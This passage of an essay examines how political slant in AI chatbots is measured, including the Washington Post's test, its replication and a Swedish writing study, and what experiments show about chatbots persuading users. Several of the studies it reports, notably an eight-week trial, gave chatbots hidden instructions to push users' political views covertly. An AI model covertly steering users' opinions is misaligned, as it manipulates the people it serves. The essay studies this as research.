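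Whether the chatbot indoctrinates students or educates them is an empirical question. Indoctrinated students would keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, whereas educated students could explain what might change their minds. A university could ask its students what might change their minds, both before and after a term with the chatbot. None of the universities in Xu and Wang's report describes such a check.

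### Views to argue against

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that. He wanted them to hear opposing arguments from people who believed and defended them. A specialised model makes this harder because the selection of text, the databases and the panel all favour one side. Students may learn to recite the Party's case against Western democracy without having heard a good argument for that system.

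Supporters can reply that these students have other sources, and that the model can present opposing views for discussion. The national standard supports this reply because it forbids refusing ordinary questions about China's political system, so a student who asks what critics say about one-party rule should get an answer.

The same standard counts harm to the national image as a violation. A developer must therefore produce a model that answers the question without making the criticism too damaging. The safe way to do this is to have the model give a weak version of the critics' case and then a firm rebuttal. Such an answer might be worse for learning than a refusal, because the student would believe they had heard the critics' case fairly presented.

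A lecturer could fix this without changing the model. The class could read an essay by a serious defender of competitive elections and then use the chatbot to prepare replies to it. The chatbot's declared standpoint would help here, because everyone would know which position its answers favour. But this depends on whether the lecturer is allowed to assign such an essay, which is a question of academic freedom that can't be resolved by changing the model.

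### Reciting values

Another objection is that a specialised model learns only to produce approved sentences. *Realistic Pitfalls and its Response Paths*, an article on using AI to assess political courses, lists "deceptive value alignment" among the risks. The term also applies to students. If software grades political essays by their resemblance to official texts, a student can earn high marks by using the right vocabulary without believing what they write.

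An expert panel can make the same mistake, because it grades samples of text. If it reads 200 answers and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 1.5%. If 30,000 students then asked one question each, up to 450 of them could get a bad answer. Even this estimate assumes that the students' questions are similar to the ones the panel reviewed. If a student argues with the chatbot for an hour, or asks it for advice on cheating rather than on integrity, the official values may have little influence on what it writes.

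Testers could check whether the model's declared values carry over to situations that do not mention them. A model that praises collective research when asked about artemisinin should also advise a student to share laboratory data with classmates. If it recommends hiding the data to win a prize, it has learned to praise collective effort but not to apply that value.

Defenders reply that the model is only an assistant. Zhang and Duan say that it always needs a person to start it, and *思想政治教育大模型应用场景构建* proposes that educator, model and learner work together. In this view, the teacher supplies the conviction and the personal example, and the model needs only to be accurate and consistent. Mi and Liu support using AI agents in the subject but still fear emotional indifference and a weaker human role.

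Huang Huadong, a counsellor at Nanchang Institute of Technology, built an AI assistant that had answered more than 8,000 enquiries, but a student still came to his office to ask whether postponing an exam would affect an award. The student already had the answer and wanted to hear a teacher say that there was no need to worry, but that it was time to prepare properly. This example of what a human adds concerns reassurance, not political belief, but students who want a person to confirm a rule about exams may want the same for a claim about how their country should be governed.

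### The official answer on democracy

If the first-year student asked a specialised model to compare Chinese and Western democracy, the design would influence every stage of the answer. The hard prompt would include an instruction to use the theory taught in the course. The search would retrieve the official definition of whole-process people's democracy and perhaps the relevant textbook chapter. The model would explain how people's congresses and consultation are supposed to give citizens a say between elections, argue that Western voters have influence only when they vote, and conclude that the Chinese system is more democratic. The panel would check the wording of the definition before considering whether a first-year student could follow the argument.

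This would answer Yang's complaint about mechanical lists of institutions and prepare the student well for the exam. But it would be a poor account of the dispute unless it also explained why many people think a government should have to face opponents who can replace it.

A version that honestly declared its values would do better while keeping the same standpoint. It would label that standpoint, as output transparency requires, and state that its developer trained it to defend this conclusion. It would link to the texts it relied on, name a critic whose argument is hard to dismiss, and tell the student where to read that argument in full. It would also disclose that there are criticisms it may not discuss. A panel that grades value correctness first would be least likely to approve that last disclosure.

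## How far chatbots' answers lean, and by what measure

A teacher can compare a specialised model's answers with the values its developer declared. A general-purpose model usually comes without such a declaration, so researchers must choose a political centre before they can measure whether it leans. People who think neutrality can be approximated expect these measurements to show developers where to correct a slant, while others, who think neutrality is impossible, reply that choosing the questions, scoring and centre already means taking a political standpoint.

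Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. In October, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) announced that OpenAI's model had mostly written neutral and balanced texts. The two teams gave the models different tasks and scored the answers differently.

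Researchers mainly measure slant by giving models political questionnaires, setting them writing tasks, or asking people from different parties to rate the models' answers.

### Questionnaires

Researchers first tested ChatGPT's politics by having it agree or disagree with political statements from questionnaires written for people. In January 2023, a team from Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. In mid-April, Brookings confirmed a claim from Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. By early May, it would write one about Trump too. A single attempt was poor evidence of anything lasting, because OpenAI could change the model and its answers could vary between attempts.

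A forced choice can also turn a weak preference into a firm answer. A model that would normally explain both sides of a tax proposal has to pick one, and small changes in wording can alter its pick. Buyl and colleagues avoided questionnaires for this reason. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, doubt that scales designed for humans are valid for models, and add that earlier tests failed to separate refusals from bias. If a model skips half the questions and gives left-wing answers to the rest, its score depends heavily on how the researcher treats the skipped questions.

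Estimates of the slant also vary. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory-based measure as an alternative to earlier survey-based tests, and their title suggests a modest lean. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and dispute the common finding that bias is small.

Even a stable questionnaire score may not predict how a model handles other tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) placed nearly all of the 26 models they tested in the libertarian left, then had models classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, and their questionnaire positions did not predict their performance on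 this task.

Questionnaires are still useful for tracking change, because researchers can repeat the same questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that only Grok had shifted noticeably among seven chatbots given political quizzes after the change of government in Washington.

### Ratings by voters

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, used voters' judgments to measure slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed pairs of anonymous answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each.

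Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants from both parties saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. They perceived the second strongest in models from Elon Musk's company xAI, although Musk promotes them as an antidote to left-wing AI.

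One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba generated an argument for abolition on the grounds that executions leave no second chance, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Participants judged that answer left-leaning, an answer from Google's Gemini neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning.

Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, and participants found them more neutral. This is good evidence that slant can be reduced, since a short instruction did so without new training.

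In a later run with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had become the model Americans saw as most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers, so they were not simply favoring answers they agreed with.

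These ratings measure perception, and people can perceive a plain fact as partisan or an evasion as fair. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and left the question to each individual. A developer who pursued only neutral ratings could end up with more answers like that. Westwood and colleagues defend their results by saying that most of their topics concern values, which facts cannot settle. That is a reasonable defence of their 30 questions, but it would not apply to a test that included vaccines.

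### Thirty-word answers

Schaul used the questions from Westwood's study but not its panel of voters. He asked six models to answer each question in no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grade pupil (aged about 14 or 15). He read the answers himself and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only the left's side on 80% of the questions and only the right's side once. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, a single public health insurer and the election of presidents by popular vote. The share of left-only answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model marketed as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%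 of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources.

OpenAI told Schaul it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. Schaul had asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable. But with 30 questions, each counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between Claude and Grok was a single question. If the questions were a random sample of American political disputes, the margin of error on ChatGPT's 80% would be about 14 points.

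The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a replication that supports Anthropic's objection. It reran the questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the restrictions step by step. The last step also dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

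| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8: left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit is an obvious cause, since a 30-word answer has little room for a second side. The models were also told not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" led them to argue for one side, although the differences in that experiment were within the margin of error.

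The fringe questions inflated the result in a different way. Most Republicans do not want to conquer territory for its resources, so an answer opposing conquest does not favor Democrats. Gemini scored better on that question because its two-sided answer included a case for conquest that few voters in either party would accept.

Some lean remained, however. As a reader of the essay pointed out, a model can mention both sides and still recommend the left-wing policy every time. To catch this, the author had two newer models rescore the answers to the remaining questions. GPT-5.5 favoured the left at least slightly in 72.6% of its answers, and Claude did in 29.5%. Judging each answer as a whole, the scorers placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed.

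GPT-5.5's answers to similar questions were 80%, 16% or 67% left-leaning, depending on the instructions, the choice of questions and the scoring. Each figure measures something real, but the 67% figure best matches what people usually mean by a lean, because it takes account of emphasis and conclusions.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing tasks in Swedish between 30 July and 12 August 2026, before Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September. Most voters ask a chatbot for help with a text rather than for its opinion, so the study examined what the models wrote.

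They took 97 policy proposals from three online voter guides, which match people with parties by comparing their answers, and added ten of their own. They combined all 107 with 77 tasks based on real users' requests, such as an essay, a letter to the editor or a tweet. Each combination came in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version:

107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model

The six models together received 148,302 prompts and returned 146,350 usable texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts by whether they supported the proposal. A text wholly in favour scored +2, one mostly in favour +1, a neutral or balanced one 0, and texts against the proposal −1 or −2.

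On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok refused three of the 77 neutrally worded tasks. Of the other 74 texts, 11 were wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Grok's average position was therefore:

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Bruinsma and colleagues then measured how far each model was from each party's position, which was also scored from −2 to +2, and averaged the distances over the 97 proposals from the voter guides. The table gives the results for the neutral prompts. Its first two columns each count the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were of the type named in the heading.

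| Model | Neutral | Wholly in favour | Distance to Left Party | Distance to Social Democrats | Distance to Moderates (centre-right) | Distance to Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
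| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Every model was numerically closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was practically as close to the Moderates. Eight parties make 28 pairs to compare for each model, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no difference remained significant. They conclude that no model clearly leaned toward one party.

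Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable to prison sentences for children and a ban on burqas in public. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Musk wants Grok to match his own politics and that more of his values appear in its texts.

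A text "in favour" supports the proposal, whichever political side the proposal comes from. The list includes both lower taxes and higher taxes on the rich, so a model that argued for everything would get many positive scores without favouring either side. No model wrote mostly against any neutrally worded proposal. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Grok's 50 one-sided results therefore partly reflect compliance with the prompts.

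The distances need similar care. The voter guides gave parties no neutral option, so every party position is −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that scored 0 on every proposal would be 1 away from a party wherever the party mildly agreed or disagreed, and 2 away wherever it felt strongly. Its average distance would be:

1 + the share of proposals on which the party chose a strong answer

A party that chose strong answers half the time would be 1.5 away from this perfectly neutral model, whatever its politics. So a party could come out closest to GPT, whose scores were often near 0, just by giving milder answers than its rivals. This weakens both the finding that the models sit in the middle of Swedish politics and any suggestion that they lean towards the Social Democrats.

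The scoring is also provisional. Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 texts for two people to code independently, but that check is unfinished. They gave every proposal the same weight, so a proposal on wolf hunting counts as much as one on leaving NATO.

*Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reported that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain Danish parties when asked whom to vote for. Balanced texts on 107 issues therefore do not show that chatbots are safe advisers on how to vote, because a model could write such texts and still name the same few parties when asked for a recommendation.

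### Why GPT looked left-wing in one test and balanced in the other

The two tests may have used different versions of GPT. Schaul tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues used "GPT Chat Latest", a changeable label that pointed to a model dated 5 May 2026. But a version difference cannot fully explain the differing results, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were included in both tests and their results changed too. DeepSeek was almost as left-leaning as GPT in the American test, yet in the Swedish test its pattern of positions was close to those of Claude and Gemini. Grok gave more left-only than right-only answers in the American test, but stood out in the Swedish one for its conservative texts on migration.

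Differences between the tasks explain more. The Swedish tasks allowed several hundred words, and GPT tended to use them to present both sides. In the replication, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 34% when the author removed the Post's instructions. The choice of questions also explains part of the difference, because the Swedish proposals came from guides meant to distinguish parties that people actually vote for.

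Differences in scoring widened the gap. In the American test, an answer counted as left-leaning if it contained only arguments from the left. In the Swedish test, a text counted as neutral if it was roughly balanced, even if it showed a mild preference. GPT may well write balanced texts that lean slightly left, and its answers would look extreme when they have room for only one argument.

The country also affects how far an answer leans, though nobody has measured by how much. Public health insurance divides Americans, but the replication's author notes that even conservatives accept it in most other English-speaking countries. An answer in favour of it is left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in Sweden. In an earlier American study with the same kind of writing tasks, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the Swedish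 results differ because Sweden is further to the left. That is plausible, but the two studies used different issues and models, and the Swedish distances partly result from the scale.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most conservative version begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. A good answer should be equally objective in both cases.

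GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side better, amplifying the user's stance, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most. The scores measure how large a fault is, not which side it favors, so a model with left-wing faults and one with right-wing faults could get the same score.

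OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased. If only 0.1% concerned politics, the figure would be 10%. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's answers to political questions are biased.

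Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which each model received 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked whether the model had helped both sides equally well, whether it had acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it had refused.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
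|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The conditions were not quite equal, because Claude had its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

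Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, although Americans had rated it the most left-leaning of the major models that same year. Both results can be true because Anthropic mostly tested whether a model does equally good work for either side when asked. A model can write equally strong speeches for both parties and still favour one when the user leaves the choice open. Similarly, every model in the Swedish study argued against a proposal at least 97% of the time when asked to, whatever it wrote by default.

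A model that grades other models may make the same errors they do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This agreement shows that the two models grade consistently, but both could be wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that they also disagreed about what counts as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair when one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. This contributed to the large difference between their grades for Llama 4.

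Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results. He and his colleagues also found that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He is a paid adviser to Meta, which develops Llama.

In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, the model acknowledged opposing political perspectives substantially more often than its predecessor. The same model gave left-only answers to 43% of the Post's questions. It probably can present both sides, as the replication also suggests, but does so less reliably when limited to 30 words.

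### What a better test would need

A test that could settle the dispute between the Post and Chalmers would run the same dated versions of the models on both sets of tasks, both in the chatbot apps and without the apps' system prompts. The testers would draw a large sample of questions from real conversations. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a share of 80% would fall from 14 points to about 2.5. They would ask each question several times, in short and long forms, and publish the scoring rules before seeing any answers.

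The testers would also report separate scores for whether an answer mentions both sides, how well it argues for each, which side it favours overall, and how often the model refuses. People from each party would rate the answers after specialists had checked the facts. The testers would then repeat the test in several countries, with some questions common to all. They would need to do this before anyone could say how much of the difference between America and Sweden comes from where each country's political centre lies and how much from the tasks.

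Such a test would measure how far a model leans from a stated centre, but not whether the American or the Swedish centre is the right one. Those who call neutrality impossible are correct about that. The American results count against the further claim, which they sometimes make, that measurements reflect only the tester's politics. Voters from both parties, a journalist and a critic of that journalist all found that OpenAI's models leaned left, though the size of the lean is much less certain than its direction. The voters and the journalist also found Gemini the most balanced.

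### Test questions and lessons

These tests used single requests outside lessons, whereas a pupil in a lesson can ask a follow-up question, object or paste in a page of the textbook. Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that the team examined models in isolation and still has to study what happens when a chatbot knows a user's earlier questions.

Some of the Swedish tasks resemble schoolwork, such as explaining a proposal in a simple paragraph, writing an essay or making notes. Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet compared the types of task, which would show teachers how GPT or Claude did on these alone. The average over all 77 tasks could look neutral even if the notes were one-sided and the policy briefs were balanced.

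The Post's test may be more relevant to schools than its critics allow. A teacher preparing a worksheet for fourteen-year-olds might ask for about 30 words at ninth-grade level, a request that the replication's author says virtually no real user makes. A school could therefore easily create the conditions that made GPT-5.5 most one-sided. Teachers can guard against this by asking for one sentence from each side.

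A left–right scale also misses much of what ideological and political education covers. Suppose a chatbot tells the first-year student that China is not a democracy because its voters cannot remove the government. A panel of Democrats and Republicans would probably see no partisan slant in that answer, although its definition of democracy conflicts with the Party's theory. The Swedish method would provide nothing to compare the answer with, because none of the 107 proposals is about whether parties should compete for power.

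## Whether students take chatbots for neutral, and whether slanted answers move them

A slanted answer matters most in a lesson if pupils think it is impartial and change their minds because of it. Neither is certain, since people can trust a source they know to be partisan and can read a one-sided answer without being persuaded. The evidence on trust includes a study of Chinese undergraduates, but the main experiments on persuasion used American and British adults.

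### Chinese undergraduates and their lecturers

Song had 207 undergraduates at two institutions in East China read ChatGPT's answers to eight questions about cooperation on AI between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Three specialists in international politics wrote the questions, including one on how the technological rivalry between China and the United States affects this cooperation. The students then commented on whether such answers could be a more trustworthy alternative to Baidu or another search engine, whether they could replace courses and seminars, and whether they helped with understanding.

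Song scored each comment by counting its positive words and subtracting its negative ones. Most comments on search engines and understanding came out favourable. Students were more divided about replacing courses, and "lack" was a prominent word in their comments on that topic.

This method can score criticism as praise. "Comprehensive" and "enough" both count as positive, so "not comprehensive enough" would score +2 unless the researcher corrected for the "not". Song describes no such correction, and "comprehensive" and "enough" were the two most prominent words in the comments on replacing courses.

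Song did not ask whether ChatGPT was neutral. Song defines trustworthiness as being well-intentioned and unbiased, but a student who called an answer "clear" may have been thinking only of its quality. Song did not test what the students had learned or compare their opinions before and after reading.

Song also interviewed five lecturers in international politics for about 40 minutes each. They thought ChatGPT could introduce basic concepts, especially to students of other subjects, but found that its answers were shallow and gave little historical background. One warned that a "technological hegemon" could use models to spread its ideology. Another said the same question may get different answers in English and Chinese, as Waight and colleagues later found. In the remarks Song quotes, the lecturers treat bias as a general risk but do not identify a slanted sentence in the eight answers.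 One even complained that the answers stayed "at the level of objective description".

Jiang and Zheng consider this appearance of objectivity dangerous. They argue that when students ask about sensitive events or historical nihilism, an answer that seems neutral may hide a mistaken ideological orientation. They offer no data on how often students fail to notice this.

### Hidden instructions to take a side

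In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was a neutral control. Jillian Fisher also led the later paper on the impossibility of political neutrality.

In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used it as a student might: about 81% of the opening messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants sought the model's opinion. Even so, Democrats who used the conservative version moved further towards conservative positions on conservative topics than Democrats who used the neutral one. Their odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high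 (*e*^0.98, from a regression coefficient of 0.98).

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. The table shows how their allocations changed, in percentage points, after they talked to a version that opposed their party's politics.

| Participants | Version | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
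| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All three versions used much the same rhetorical techniques, but they framed the budget differently. The conservative version stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equity and vulnerable residents. A pupil who has learned to watch for pushy language could miss the difference in framing. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also concludes that subtle framing by seemingly neutral chatbots can shape civic judgements.

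Even the neutral version, which had declined to take a stance on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire, moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support. One of the topics liberals usually support was the Lacey Act, an American law against wildlife trafficking, and some participants may simply have liked the law once they knew what it did.

### A model's default slant

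When pupils use a general-purpose chatbot, the slant they encounter will usually be its default, not the result of a secret instruction to argue for one side. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested such defaults while Joe Biden was still expected to be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 American presidential election. Of the 935 registered voters they recruited, 695 had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions.

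Nobody told the models to persuade, but all three spoke more favourably of Biden. Among the voters who chatted with them, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead makes the change look large, because voters divided 100 points between the candidates, and anyone who moved from 50–50 to 51–49 counted as a new Biden voter. Biden's average rose only from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the models added 1.5 to 2.3 points.

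These models are now old, and the cause of the shift is uncertain. The voters who chatted received information about the candidates' policies that the control group did not, so they might have shifted even if the models had been even-handed.

A newer experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues found no such effect from models' default behaviour. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, mostly after a three-minute chat with a model. For each topic, they chose models that had given especially conservative or liberal answers in their earlier tests. Some models received hidden instructions to argue for the side they had favoured in those tests, while others only had to stay on topic.

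The instructions increased the models' influence by 10.6 percentage points. Without them, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. A model told to present both sides also had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

The results don't rule out a small effect. If opinion on a proposal was evenly split, people who talked to a conservative-leaning model could still have differed by up to about 4 points from those who talked to a liberal-leaning one. A model's survey answers may also poorly predict what it writes in a chat, just as questionnaire positions failed to predict how models classified news. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot whose default answers really are one-sided, as GPT-5.5's often were when the Washington Post limited it to 30 words.

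### Open persuasion

Developers can also build a chatbot to persuade, as a specialised model for ideological and political education is partly meant to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations increased agreement with that position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

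Models were most persuasive when told to use many facts and much evidence. Their effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under a basic instruction to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than 1 point. If this holds in Chinese universities, the student profiles at Chongqing University would make its AI counsellor only slightly more persuasive, while a large database of supporting facts might have a larger effect.

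However, an argument with more factual claims can also contain more errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A pupil may be convinced by an argument full of factual claims without being able to check them.

Lin and colleagues found chatbots similarly persuasive in election experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on their work, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About a third of the shift in their views persisted weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so disclosing a chatbot's purpose does not make it harmless.

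Yan and Qin expected students to accept a machine's lesson "in mouth but not in heart". The lasting effects are evidence against this as a general rule. A human would not necessarily do better in a text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. But Yan and Qin want a lecturer to set an example over a whole term, which a debater typing to a stranger cannot do.

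### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments talked about politics because researchers asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for a four-week adjustment period and then eight weeks of treatment.

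For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

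Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points.

Opportunities to persuade were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject. The instructions increased the share of people who received a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points. If all of the effect came from those people, its size among them was:

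0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is a weak form of persuasion. The hidden attempts had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This is reasonable when the main obstacle to a chatbot's influence is that people rarely discuss politics with it. A compulsory political course removes that obstacle if the lecturer tells students to ask a chatbot about Chinese and Western democracy.

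Another test in the same study more closely resembles a lesson. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave one group a balanced account of the advantages and disadvantages, and the other a more positive account. The positive account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The one-sided chatbot therefore had a modest but lasting effect on adults who were assigned a topic.

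### Noticing and warnings

In the experiment with the three versions of GPT-3.5, 54% of people who used a slanted version recognised it as biased. The slanted answers swayed them about as much as they swayed those who did not recognise the bias. Fisher and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that they asked about bias only after the conversation, so they may have missed some protective effect of recognising it.

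People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed less in some comparisons, including Democrats discussing conservative topics, though they may also have differed in education or confidence. In Aldahoul and colleagues' larger experiment, familiarity with language models, interest in politics and following a wide range of news had no detectable protective effect.

In the eight-week study, participants who used the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it about as much. A pupil who is uneasy about a chatbot might therefore keep using it, especially if the school requires it.

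There is stronger evidence for warning people before a conversation. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of messages. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

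On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one. The warning therefore reduced persuasion by:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

People who saw the warning wrote more and argued harder. Only 22% of them abandoned the belief completely, compared with 34% of those who didn't see it.

This protection has a drawback. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus and had been told to be truthful, so the arguments that the warning made people resist were probably right. A lecturer who tells students that ChatGPT serves Western interests might protect them from a slanted account of democracy, but might also make them doubt an accurate account of how Britain elects its Parliament. It would be better to warn them about specific weaknesses, such as a missing definition of democracy, and have them check the answer for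 those.

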